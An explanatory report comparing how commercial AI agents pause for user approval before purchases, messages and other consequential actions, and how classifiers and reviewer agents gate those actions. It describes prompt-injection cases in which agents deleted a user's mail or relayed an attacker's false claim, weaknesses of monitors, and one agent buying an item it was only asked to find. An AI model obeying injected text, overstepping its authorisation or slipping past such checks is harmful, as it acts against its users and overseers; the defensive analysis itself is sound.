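According to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, the company's agent for office work, Copilot Cowork, asks before certain actions, including writing files, and shows a preview with a button that names the action, such as "Send", "Post" or "Create". A user approving an email can check the recipient and the text in the same window.

### Critical points and open-source agents

Microsoft Research uses the term "critical point" for a moment when its browsing agents must stop. It first gave this rule to *Fara-7B*, a small model that anyone can download, released on 24 November 2025. Its instructions are to go as far as possible but stop before a checkout, booking, purchase, order, phone call or email. If the user asks it to order running shoes in size 12, it should find a suitable pair and put them in the cart, but not place the order. If the user asks it to phone a restaurant,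 it should find the number but not call.

Both users have asked for the final step, so Fara-7B's instructions evidently don't treat the original request as permission. Its successor works differently. The model card Microsoft's *Fara1.5-4B*, dated 21 May 2026, gives three reasons to stop:

1. The task needs personal information that the user hasn't supplied.
2. The request is ambiguous or lacks a detail needed for the next decision.
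3. The next action is irreversible, and the user hasn't explicitly authorised it.

Unless it has explicit authorisation, Fara1.5 should stop before it enters personal or card details, completes a purchase or booking, makes a call, sends an email, submits a job application or signs in to an account. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* explains that the developers wanted to keep these stops without blocking useful work such as filling in forms.

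The new rule lets Fara1.5 make a payment that the user authorised in the first message, whereas OpenAI's developer guide doesn't accept pre-approval for payments. The model has to judge what that message authorised. "Order new size 12 running shoes" specifies the action but not the brand, shop or price. A cautious model would stop because the request is ambiguous, while a more literal one might treat "order" as permission to buy the first pair in the right size. Microsoft doesn't define explicit authorisation, so either response seems to fit the rule.

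Microsoft's examples don't include money transfers or password changes. A transfer is probably irreversible enough to qualify, but it's less clear that a password change is, since a user who knows the new password can change it again.

The person who installs one of these open-source agents has more control over when it stops than a Chrome or Edge user does. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* describes an agent that seeks approval before potentially irreversible actions and lets the user set how often it asks. The user can also edit the agent's plan before it starts. MagenticLite, which replaced Magentic-UI and runs Fara1.5, still pauses at critical points. It does this when running code as well as when using the browser, so deleting files with a command should lead to the same kind of question as submitting a form.

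Someone who installs Fara1.5 without MagenticLite has to supply most of the protection. Microsoft makes that person responsible for isolating the browser, limiting which sites the agent can visit, monitoring it and being able to halt it. The installer also gives the model a block of instructions that includes the rule about critical points. Microsoft recommends using those instructions word for word, but an installer could delete the rule. The model might still stop because of its training, but that isn't guaranteed.

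### Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity added permission requests to its Comet browser in November 2025. AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025) reported that Comet needs the user's approval before it clicks links, fills in forms or extracts data from a page, and that the approval lasts for the rest of the task. Comet asks earlier than most of the other agents, which can click around a familiar site without asking, because a click on a link rarely commits the user to anything.

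Comet also asks for explicit permission during a task before it logs in to an account or makes a purchase, according to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*. LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* quotes a post by Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that mentions asking permission to take on a task and to transact on the user's behalf. These are news reports about an announcement, so they are weaker evidence of the exact rule than a help page would be.

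When Comet offers to take on a task, the user can do it themselves, allow Comet to do it once, or give ongoing permission. The Hans India describes Comet's stops for logins and purchases separately from this choice, which suggests that they apply even after a user gives ongoing permission. If they don't, one click could let Comet make every later purchase without asking. The reported examples of stops don't include messages, bank transfers or changes to account settings.

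### Mistral's Work agent

Mistral AI has the broadest rule for messages and edits. According to the company's undated *Safety and approvals*, its agent, Work, stops before creating, modifying, sending, posting or deleting anything in an outside system. Accepting a calendar invitation and deleting a customer's record both need approval.

Work can apply such a broad rule because it mostly acts through connectors (links to services such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub) rather than by clicking on a screen. Unlike clicks on a web page, a connector's functions have names, such as "Get Issue" or "Delete Comment", so Mistral can sort them in advance into those that only read information and those that change something. Because it mostly uses connectors, Work is also a borderline case of a computer-use agent.

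When Work asks, the user can choose "Continue" to approve that one action, "Decline" to cancel it, or "Always allow" to let Work use that function without asking for the rest of the session. Users can also set individual functions to "Always allow" ahead of time in each connector's settings. Mistral considers this usually safe for functions that only read, but advises users to keep approving deletions and other changes by hand until they trust the connector.

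Clicking "Always allow" permits every use of a function, not just the one Work is asking about. A user who clicks it when Work is about to email a colleague has apparently also let Work email a client, a competitor or the whole company for the rest of the session. Mistral's promise that nothing important happens in a connected tool without the user's approval is therefore true only if a standing permission counts as approval.

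Mistral's Work starts immediately, without asking the user to approve a plan. It shows its steps as it goes, but the user may press the stop button too late. Mistral warns that users should consider an action done once it has reached the outside system, so the approval window is the last dependable chance to prevent a mistake.

Mistral doesn't mention purchases, bank transfers or sign-ins. A payment through a connector would presumably count as creating something, and so need approval. An organisation's administrators can disable a connector for everyone, which is a firmer barrier than any user's settings.

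### The rules compared

The MIT AI Agent Index gives only a rough picture of approval rules like these. Its entry for Comet records that users can watch, pause or stop the agent, and that it was unclear whether other ways of monitoring it existed. The index has a separate field for approval requirements, but for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that field contains one line, and its only example is checking out a shopping cart. The entry doesn't show whether the agent would ask before deleting a file.

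In the table, "Not listed" means the action doesn't appear in the rule or the reported examples. The agent may still stop for it.

| Agent and date of rule | Purchases | Messages | Sign-ins | Money transfers | Account changes | Can the user turn the pause off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse (August 2026) | Hand-off | Confirm | Permission to use a saved password | Hand-off | Hand-off to create an account; settings not listed | No setting given |
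| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (7 October 2025) | Confirm | Confirm | Not listed | Confirm | Not listed | Developers may not bypass a required confirmation |
| Copilot in Edge (August 2026) | "Attention and supervision" | "Attention and supervision" | Not listed | Monitor or hand-off on banking sites | Not listed | Only for site approvals, as far as Microsoft says |
| Copilot Actions in Windows (October and December 2025) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Only for access to folders |
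| Comet (November 2025) | Ask permission | Not listed | Ask permission | Not listed | Not listed | Unclear for purchases and sign-ins |
| Mistral Work (undated) | Not listed | Approve | Not listed | Not listed | Approve if it changes a connected tool | Yes, for each function |
| Fara1.5 (21 May 2026) | Confirm unless authorised | Confirm unless authorised | Confirm unless authorised | Not listed; probably irreversible | Not listed | Yes, by authorising the action in the request |

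Developers agree most about purchases. Every rule in the table that mentions purchases requires the user to be involved in some way, though with Fara1.5 this can happen in advance. The rules cover account changes much less. OpenAI makes the user complete a password change personally, but neither Google nor Microsoft lists password changes in any of these rules. This gap is surprising because a stolen or mistyped password can do more lasting harm than buying the wrong item.

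Whether an agent stops for sign-ins depends partly on where its browser runs. An agent in the user's own Chrome or Edge can use accounts that are already signed in, so the user may never see a login page. A remote browser starts signed out, so Gemini Spark, which uses one, has to stop at sign-in and wait for the user. This pause lets the user reconsider which accounts the agent should enter, a chance that users of local browsers may not get.

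The products also differ in how much a single "yes" covers. It can cover a website in Edge, a function in Mistral's Work, a task in Comet, and whatever the user's first message authorised in Fara1.5. Suppose a user approves one email to a colleague and the agent then drafts another to a client. Work would send the second email without asking if the user chose "Always allow" for the first. Fara1.5 should stop, because the user authorised only the first email.

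## What decides, at the moment of acting, whether the agent stops?

An agent may stop before a consequential action because its developer trained it to ask or gave it written instructions to ask, because the model's reply carries a signal that makes the surrounding software ask, or because a separate classifier blocks the action. When an agent relies only on training or written instructions, the model doing the task also has to notice that it should stop. With a signal or a classifier, another system makes that judgement. Most products combine several of these methods.

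One task shows how they differ. A supplier emails a small business to ask whether Thursday delivery would suit, and attaches a £480 invoice with a link to pay by card. The owner opens the email and tells an agent, "reply to this supplier and pay the invoice".

### A habit trained into the model

Operator relied mainly on training. OpenAI graded actions by risk, then trained the model to ask before finalising the risky ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes an agent that "asks for input at critical points". The model itself decides when to stop. Given a screenshot of a finished draft, it returns a question instead of a click on "Send". The surrounding program then has no action to run, so the task waits for the user.

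Operator should draft the reply to the supplier's email and ask whether to send it. On the payment page, it should hand control to the owner to enter the card details, then ask for confirmation before submitting the payment. Watch mode would also apply while Operator was in the owner's webmail. If the supplier accepted only bank transfers, Operator should refuse to make the payment.

Even Operator relied on written instructions as well as training. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes from a copy of the instructions that Johann Rehberger obtained. They required the model to ask before the final step of any task with "external side effects", such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. An observer therefore couldn't tell whether Operator stopped at a checkout because of its training or its instructions.

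A trained habit is hard to change. If OpenAI found that Operator asked too rarely about calendar changes, for example, it would have to train the model further to correct the habit itself. A trained habit is also specific to one model. In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on its newer o3 model, but left developers on the older version (OpenAI, 2025). After that, further training of one model would not have changed the other.

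Training can also make a model ask for confirmation unnecessarily, and OpenAI now checks its general models for this. Its developer guide, *GPT-6 Astra*, warns that this model is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expected it to continue.

The more basic weakness is that the model has to recognise the risky step before it can ask for confirmation. If it mistakes a "Pay now" button for a link to a summary page, the same mistake leads it to click the button and gives it no reason to ask first.

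### A written policy that the model follows

Before GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, OpenAI trained one confirmation policy into its computer-use models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it trained GPT-5.4 to follow whatever written confirmation policy the model receives. OpenAI can therefore edit the policy without retraining the model.

OpenAI puts its written rules in the system message, a block of text that the model receives before the conversation. A developer who builds a product on the model can add more rules in a developer message. Under what OpenAI calls an instruction hierarchy, its own rules outrank the developer's, which outrank the user's.

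In use, the arrangement works like this:

1. The model receives OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions and any confirmation policy from the developer.
2. It receives the user's request and the current screen.
3. It works out its next action and which rule covers it.
4. If the rules call for a confirmation, it returns a question instead of the action.
5. The developer's software shows the question to the user and sends back the answer.

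If the developer has copied OpenAI's sample policy, the agent should stop before sending the reply, even though the owner asked for it, because the policy requires a new confirmation for every message. Under the same policy, the agent should also stop before typing the card number, unless the owner has already approved that specific use of it. It should stop again before paying.

If the developer sells the agent to companies that answer hundreds of supplier emails a day, the developer could write a policy that lets the agent send routine replies without confirmation but still makes it stop before payments. It is less clear whether the developer could also remove the payment stop. OpenAI's own rules would prevent that if they cover payments, but the system card doesn't list which actions count as high-risk.

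OpenAI gives three reasons for the design. OpenAI can correct its own rules quickly when it finds a problem, developers can adapt theirs, and users could one day have their own settings, for instance to make the agent stricter in some areas. OpenAI had not yet offered users such settings when GPT-5.4 came out.

A year earlier, in March 2025, OpenAI first let developers use Operator's model and warned that their ability to change the system message made it easier to get the model to take actions its policy forbids. The hierarchy partly addresses that problem, since a developer can now edit one set of rules but has no authority to overrule the other. But the model enforces the ranking itself, and no separate program checks that it has put the right rule first.

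How well a written policy works also depends on its wording and what it covers. "Confirm important emails" doesn't specify which emails are important, so the model has to infer it. A policy that covers payments but not subscriptions may let an agent start a free trial that later charges the card. Because policies differ, two products built on the same model can stop at different points, and customers usually can't read either policy.

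### When to ask

OpenAI advises doing the safe work first and asking immediately before the risky step. The agent can therefore read the supplier's email, open the invoice, compare the amount with the original order and draft a reply without interrupting anyone. If it asked "Shall I reply and pay?" at the start, a yes would only repeat the owner's instruction. Once the draft is ready and the payment page is open, the owner can check the recipient, the wording and the amount.

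Typing the card number counts as sending it, so the agent must ask for confirmation before typing the number rather than just before submitting the payment form.

The agent can ask about the email and the payment together only if both are imminent and well defined. If the reply accepts Thursday and the total is final, the agent could ask, "Shall I send this reply to Harlow Timber and pay it £480 with the card ending 4417?" But if the reply queries a charge on the invoice, the right amount depends on the supplier's answer, so the agent should ask only about the email and ask about the payment later.

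When the agent asks for confirmation, it has to explain the action, its risk and how it will carry the action out, so "OK to continue?" wouldn't be enough even at the right moment.

Google offers developers sample instructions with similar timing. In its example of sending money, the agent goes to the payment page, enters the recipient and the amount, and stops before clicking the final "Send" button. Google also tells the agent to look at the latest screen after the user says yes, before doing anything else. This is sensible because a price can change or a session can expire while the user is deciding.

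Google's sample is less clear about sensitive details. Its general procedure has the agent ask after it has entered all the necessary information, but its list of actions to confirm includes revealing a bank account or credit card number. An agent following the procedure would therefore type a card number before getting the confirmation that the list requires. OpenAI's rule has the agent ask first.

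Asking late can cause delays. The owner may have gone to lunch by the time the agent reaches the payment page, leaving an almost finished task waiting for an hour. If the agent had asked at the start, the owner would have been at the desk, but would have had no draft to read and no confirmed total.

### A signal that tells the software to ask

Google's computer-use models can attach a warning to a proposed action. The model doesn't have to phrase a question. An internal safety system classifies the action, and Google's programming interface passes the result to the developer's software in a field called `safety_decision`. According to Google, the exchange runs as follows:

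1. The model proposes an action, such as a click. Recent models add a short "intent" that explains it.
2. If the safety system wants the user's approval, the reply also contains the value `require_confirmation` and an explanation.
3. The software shows the explanation to the user and waits.
4. If the user agrees, the software performs the click and returns the result with a `safety_acknowledgement`, which records the approval.

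The safety system can also allow the action without comment or block it.

Gemini 3 models and their successors need approval for actions in seven categories: financial transactions, changes to sensitive records, communications, account creation, changes to files and other data, consent to cookies and privacy prompts, and legal agreements. The supplier's task involves at least two of them. Clicking "Send" is a communication, so the software should ask the owner before sending the reply. Clicking "Pay" is a financial transaction, so the safety system may ask for confirmation or block the click.

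The agent might stop before it reaches the payment form. If the supplier's website opens with a cookie banner, Google's rule requires the user to take over and answer it. Clicking "Reject all" is much less serious than paying £480, but it makes a legal choice on the owner's behalf.

Developers can switch off some of the categories. In Google's example, the developer of an agent that archives old log files disables the category for changes to data, because the agent would otherwise keep asking before doing its one task. Google treats this setting only as a preference, so the reply may still require confirmation, and Google tells developers to keep the code that handles it.

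This arrangement lets a product show an approval window with buttons instead of relying on the model to write a good question. It also gives the developer a record of which actions needed approval and whether it came. Its weakness is that it depends on the developer's software to ask. That software receives the proposed click together with the warning and also controls the mouse, so a badly written program could click without waiting for the owner, even though Google's terms forbid developers to bypass a required confirmation.

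In Google's sample code, the function for getting the user's confirmation prints the explanation and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is a placeholder, and a comment beside it gives "TERMINATE" as the alternative, but a developer who copied it unchanged could accidentally build an agent that explains each risky step and then takes it without the user's approval.

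In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Google says that, in addition to using the signal, it trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions and to follow a developer's written instruction to ask about them. A user might therefore get a question from the model in one case and an approval window from the software in another. The developer can also add a function that the model calls to hand control back to the user, with a reason.

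OpenAI has also used interface signals. When it released Operator's model to developers, it included automatic checks for prompt injection and sensitive websites. OpenAI described these checks as an early warning, again leaving the developer's software to act on them.

### Claude's auto mode

An action classifier can approve actions in place of the user, as in Anthropic's auto mode. Anthropic first built auto mode for Claude Code, where the agent mostly runs commands and edits files, and says Claude in Chrome uses the same mechanism. The fullest description, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, covers the Claude Code version, so some details below may differ in the browser.

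Before Claude acts on a web page or a file, a separate probe scans the content for prompt injection. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning, and Claude may check with the user before going on. The classifier comes in later, when Claude proposes an action:

1. Simple rules let harmless actions through, such as reading a file or searching for text. In Claude Code, edits inside the current project also pass, since a programmer can review and undo them.
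2. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision on everything else, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier examines it again and reasons through the case. This second look is there to clear false alarms.
4. The action runs if either check allows it. Otherwise Claude receives a refusal and the reason.

The classifier compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. The default block list has more than twenty rules, covering actions such as destroying data, sending it to a service the user never named, and weakening security settings. Users can add their own rules and name the outside services they trust.

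The comparison with the user's request is deliberately strict. Even an action that would help needs the user's authorisation. In Anthropic's example, a user says "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared computer. If Claude picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant a different job. Likewise, "can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't authorise a repair.

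Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but withholds Claude's explanations and the contents of the files and pages Claude has read. As a result, Claude can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and text that an attacker has hidden in a file or page can't reach the classifier directly.

The supplier's task shows the drawback of this design. The classifier can see that the owner asked for a reply, so it should let Claude send one. But it doesn't see the supplier's email, so it can't easily check whether Claude is writing to the address in that email. It would also have no invoice to compare with the amount of a payment. In Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's ban on purchases should stop the payment before it reaches the classifier, so the owner would have to make the payment.

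A browser may make the problem worse because a click may be only a pair of coordinates, whereas a command to delete a folder includes the folder's name. Anthropic doesn't explain how the classifier identifies what is under the cursor if it has no access to the page, though the browser version may receive more information than the one in Claude Code.

After a block, Claude can look for a safer way to continue, but Anthropic instructs it not to work around the refusal. For example, if the classifier blocked a reply because Claude had added an unrelated customer to the recipients, Claude could remove that customer and try again. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running without an interface for asking, it shuts down.

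The classifier also checks work that Claude passes to a helper agent. Claude's instructions look like a user's to the helper, so an action that nobody authorised could appear to be a direct request. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the helper starts and the helper's actions again when it finishes.

Anthropic reports one main weakness. When the classifier wrongly allows an action, it has usually detected the danger but accepted something that only resembles permission. For example, approval for one force-push, a command that can overwrite other people's work, doesn't cover the next one. In the supplier example, the same mistake would be treating "reply to this supplier" as permission to agree to a price rise mentioned in the same email.

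### OpenAI's Auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. Most actions stay within those limits and need no review. To do anything outside them, Codex has to request approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user.

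Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain why OpenAI uses a second agent to review actions. The main agent's goal is to finish the task, so it may treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the action should go ahead, based on the user's intentions, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely effects. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

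OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer usually receives the exact request, the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the agent's earlier actions and their results. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. If Codex had opened the supplier's invoice, the reviewer could in principle compare the amount with the proposed payment. But it would also be reading text written by the supplier, or by someone posing as the supplier, which could be meant to mislead it. Anthropic tried to avoid that risk by showing its classifier less, and accepted the risk of missing errors that such a comparison could catch.

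After a refusal, the main agent receives the reason and is told not to pursue the same result by another route. It may continue only with a much safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. Auto-review ends the agent's current stretch of work after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. A review that times out is recorded separately, and the agent is told that the timeout doesn't mean the action is unsafe.

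Few requests reach the user. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals, and the other three ended with a question to the user.

A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one more attempt at that exact action. Even then the request goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of block. In most of the arrangements described so far, by contrast, the user's approval is final.

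How much Auto-review would protect the owner in the supplier's task depends on which tools Codex uses. If Codex sends the reply through a connected email app that requires approval, the reviewer decides whether to allow it, and would probably do so because the owner asked for a reply. If Codex opens the supplier's payment site in its browser, the reviewer checks the visit to the new site. But OpenAI doesn't list individual clicks on a site among the actions that trigger a review, so a stop at the "Pay" button would have to come from the model's own confirmation policy. If Codex operates an accounting program by clicking on the desktop, the request to use that program still goes directly to the owner.

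Auto-review's main limitation is that it reviews an action only when the agent has to ask to cross a boundary, and the agent can make a payment entirely within a website it already has permission to use. OpenAI also warns that the reviewer can make mistakes and shouldn't be the only protection.

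## Why did developers choose these pauses?

OpenAI and Anthropic say they make their agents pause mainly because an agent may get a task wrong or an attacker may trick it into working against its user. Both reasons concern actions the user didn't want. Neither company says it added a pause in case users regret an action they clearly requested and the agent carried out correctly.

### How OpenAI graded the risks

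OpenAI based Operator's rules partly on problems it saw in testing. Company staff first tried a version with no safeguards, and had to step in before it did any real harm. OpenAI then added protections and had outside testers from twenty countries look for ways around them. Its legal, security and policy teams also gave feedback.

OpenAI graded each task or action by severity and reversibility and chose its safeguard accordingly. Operator had to ask before it deleted a calendar event, made a purchase or sent an email. Watch mode covered email accounts because the agent might accidentally share something private there. Operator refused the riskiest tasks, such as stock trading.

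OpenAI's list of risky actions had at least 20 categories, but the company didn't publish its grades for them, so outsiders can't check how it weighed severity against reversibility. The action that is harder to undo can be the less harmful one. Most emails do little damage even though nobody can unsend them, while a large payment that a bank may be able to recover could still leave the customer without the money for weeks.

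OpenAI also sorted the risks into harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and attacks by websites. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists confirmations as a protection against mistakes and attacks, but not against harmful requests. This makes sense because someone who wants to buy illegal goods will approve the purchase.

### Thirteen mistakes in 100 tasks

To measure how often Operator made mistakes, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 prompts similar to those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI described the other five as possibly severe or to some degree irreversible:

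- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which Operator wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

This is reasonable evidence that the agent needed supervision, but the test was small, and the prompts weren't a random sample of real tasks because OpenAI chose them before Operator had any public users. Even with a random sample, five serious errors in 100 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

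OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by "approximately 90%", but doesn't explain how it got this figure. It may have run the same 100 prompts again, but a 90% cut would have left about one error of any kind, too few to support a precise estimate. OpenAI doesn't define "risk", which could mean the number of errors or a total weighted by severity. It also doesn't say whether real users read the confirmation requests and noticed what was wrong.

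The 90% figure is close to Operator's confirmation recall: it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI may have assumed that a mistake does no harm as long as the agent asks first. If so, the 90% figure depends on users catching nearly every mistake they are asked to confirm, and OpenAI didn't report testing whether they do.

The number is also easy to mistake for a drop in how often the model makes errors. The journalist Jon Keegan, in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer*, reported that OpenAI had cut the error rate by about 90%. A confirmation gives the user a chance to notice a wrong recipient before the email goes out, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

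How much a confirmation request helps the user catch a mistake depends on what the agent shows. A user would probably notice the wrong dish if the request listed the order. A request like "Remove labels from 40 emails?" would be much less useful, because the mistake would be in which emails the agent selected, and the request doesn't list them.

The medication reminder is the hardest of the five to grade. A wrong date takes seconds to fix, but the user may miss a dose before anyone notices the mistake. A rule based only on the type of action could easily treat setting a reminder as harmless. The "medical-care actions" in OpenAI's current advice to developers might cover this case.

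When OpenAI released Operator's model to developers in March 2025, it reported that the model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of tasks on a desktop computer. The score was evidence that the model was unreliable at these tasks, and OpenAI recommended human oversight for work outside the browser.

OpenAI was also concerned that ChatGPT agent could reveal private data by mistake. The agent could have access to a user's email and files, and might type something from them into an online form without the user expecting it. This helps explain why OpenAI wants the agent to stop before typing sensitive data as well as before paying.

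### Instructions from an attacker

Anthropic puts more emphasis on prompt injection. *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, the updated version of the company's 2025 pilot announcement, calls permissions the "first line of defense" against such attacks. These permissions are the user's control over which sites Claude may use and the confirmations before high-risk actions.

Anthropic tested Claude on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, all in "autonomous mode", an experimental option in which Claude worked without most of the usual confirmations. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with Anthropic's new safeguards. These results show that the danger was real, but not how much confirmations help, because the improvement came from other defences. Anthropic's announcement included no figure for the default mode, in which Claude asked the user before high-risk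 actions.

One successful attack, the email about "mailbox hygiene", led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. The default mode might not have prevented this, because Anthropic's examples of actions that needed confirmation were publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data, not deleting. Claude also described the deletion as requested by the security team. When the model decides whether to ask, an attacker who convinces it that an action is routine may also convince it that it doesn't need to ask. After Anthropic added new defences, Claude recognised the email as a likely phishing attempt and ignored it, so the user had nothing to approve.

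Some attacks use text that the user can't see. Anthropic tested a separate set of four browser-specific attacks, which included hidden form fields and instructions in web addresses and tab titles. Its new safeguards reduced their success rate from 35.7% to zero. A confirmation would be a poor defence against a hidden field unless it listed all the data the agent was about to submit, because a user who saw only the visible form could approve it without knowing about the rest.

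The agent's question can also repeat the attacker's false claim. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to check Gmail, and the inbox contains an email with instructions for the agent to take a survey. Operator tells the user that "an email from you" requests this and asks whether to go ahead. OpenAI presents this as a successful defence. The pause did keep Operator from obeying at once, but a real user would still have to realise that they had never sent the email.

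OpenAI describes confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "speed bumps" for attackers, a more modest claim than Anthropic's "first line of defense". OpenAI had other defences, but they were imperfect. Training and other changes to Operator's model lowered its susceptibility from 62% to 23% on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it. ChatGPT agent's model resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and pass on private data, though OpenAI tested it without the product's other protections.

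Willison accepted that Anthropic had been open about the risks, but called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". The figure is the share of deliberate attacks that worked, not the share of all browsing sessions that would end badly. But an attacker can keep trying, and if every attempt had an independent 11.2% chance of success, at least one of six attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some attacks work repeatedly and others never do, but a low rate per attempt can still add up to a serious risk.

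Willison noted that Anthropic didn't recommend autonomous mode and that Claude asked before high-risk actions by default, but he still thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these security risks. His objection is a more direct challenge to confirmations than the 11.2% figure, which came from tests that mostly left them out. An attack that fools the model may also fool a busy person reading a one-line question.

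Anthropic has since conceded part of Willison's first point, writing in November 2025 that even a 1% attack success rate was a "meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) similarly wrote that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has also acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved.

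Even so, when Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available in 2026, it cited its stronger defences as its reason for letting a classifier approve actions instead of having Claude ask about each one. Anthropic says the classifier receives the latest screenshot, which should help it work out what a click will do. The change partly answers Willison's doubt about users' judgement by relying on that judgement less often. But Anthropic's evidence for the change comes from tests of attacks, which don't measure how many ordinary mistakes, such as an email to the wrong client, a user would have caught if Claude had asked.

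### Whose interests do the pauses serve?

Most of the reasons developers give are about carrying out the user's wishes. When it launched Operator, OpenAI promised that users would be "firmly in control". In its sample instructions for developers, OpenAI calls for "informed, specific consent" before an agent exposes sensitive data or causes irreversible harm. That standard requires the agent to find out whether the user understands and wants the action, but not to judge whether the action is good for the user.

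The rules also protect people other than the user. OpenAI counts harm to "others" in its grading, and an email to the wrong recipient can reveal a colleague's private information as well as the user's. Confirmation doesn't always protect these people. An employer might ask an agent to choose between job applicants, and a confirmation would only let the employer approve a decision that could be unfair to the applicants. Operator declined to make that kind of decision. ChatGPT agent's rules similarly required it to refuse high-stakes decisions about housing, employment or credit when they relied on highly sensitive personal data.

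OpenAI's current rules leave more room for such work. *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, prohibits automating high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, employment and finance "without human review", but doesn't specify who should do the review. A landlord who uses an agent to screen tenants might comply by personally checking its choices, although the tenants would still depend on the landlord's fairness.

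Concern about liability may well have influenced the design too, but there is less evidence for this motive. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given it as a reason in anything published about these pauses. OpenAI did consult its legal team about Operator's risks, and a confirmation leaves a record that the user approved the order, which could help the company in a dispute over a wrong purchase.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to limit these pauses. It worked with companies such as DoorDash, Instacart and Uber on Operator, and suggested that agents could help businesses that wanted "higher rates of conversion", meaning more visitors who buy something. Asking for confirmation just before payment gives buyers a chance to back out, although it could also save a shop the cost of refunding a wrong order.

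### Do pauses protect users from their own choices?

Asking for confirmation can protect users from their own instructions, even when the agent has made no mistake and nobody has attacked it. For example, someone might come home angry and tell an agent to email their manager a letter of resignation. The agent writes the email as asked but stops before sending it. The user reads the draft, remembers they have rent to pay and clicks "no".

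OpenAI says confirmations let the user step in "even if the model has made a mistake", and Anthropic discusses them as a defence against prompt injection. OpenAI doesn't list preventing regret as a reason. Pauses designed for that purpose might include a waiting period, or a stricter check for large payments than for small ones. OpenAI's advice to developers contains neither, and its agents ask about the next action without asking whether the original request was wise.

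Refusals are a better place to look for this motive because they apply even when the user has clearly asked for the action. Operator's refusal to trade stocks is one of the closest cases. OpenAI said only that the risk was too significant, and its usage rules for Operator treated automated trading as a regulated activity. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) similarly listed stock trading under "High Stakes Domains" in a passage about following laws and rules. OpenAI didn't mention people who trade impulsively or lose money on an investment they chose themselves.

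The risk of mistakes by the agent could explain OpenAI's caution about finance equally well. OpenAI's example of a severe error is transferring a large sum to the wrong party. The company had Operator refuse banking transactions "in this early stage", which suggests that it expected to relax the rule as the agent improved. ChatGPT agent refused account transfers because of their "elevated consequences", which refers to how much could go wrong. The current requirement for human review of high-stakes financial actions would also do little to prevent regret, since an impulsive investor could approve their own trade.

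Restrictions on gambling are harder to explain by the agent's mistakes alone, because a user could regret a bet that the agent placed correctly. In 2025, OpenAI listed gambling, along with buying regulated goods, among the "harmful or disallowed" tasks that ChatGPT agent should refuse, without explaining why. Its current policies ban real-money gambling under the heading "Protect people". The same list includes the promotion of self-harm and disordered eating, so the heading isn't reserved for harm to others. OpenAI may therefore have wanted to protect gamblers themselves, although they can still place bets without the agent. It may also have wanted to avoid an activity that many countries restrict by licence and age.

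The clearest hint that developers were concerned for users' own welfare is Keegan's report that OpenAI's launch rules for Operator barred "high-stakes decisions" that might affect the user's safety or well-being. That could cover harmful choices users had made freely, but it could equally mean bad decisions by the agent. The July 2025 version of the rules doesn't mention users' well-being. It bars automated decisions in sensitive areas "without human involvement", so it requires a person to take part in the decision, whether or not they choose well.

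## How reliably do agents ask when they should?

In OpenAI's tests, its agents asked for confirmation in a little over nine out of ten cases that needed it, and almost always before a payment. A longer task can include several consequential actions, so there is still a real chance that an agent will miss a confirmation. At least one released agent has bought something that its user had only asked it to look for.

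### Operator and ChatGPT agent

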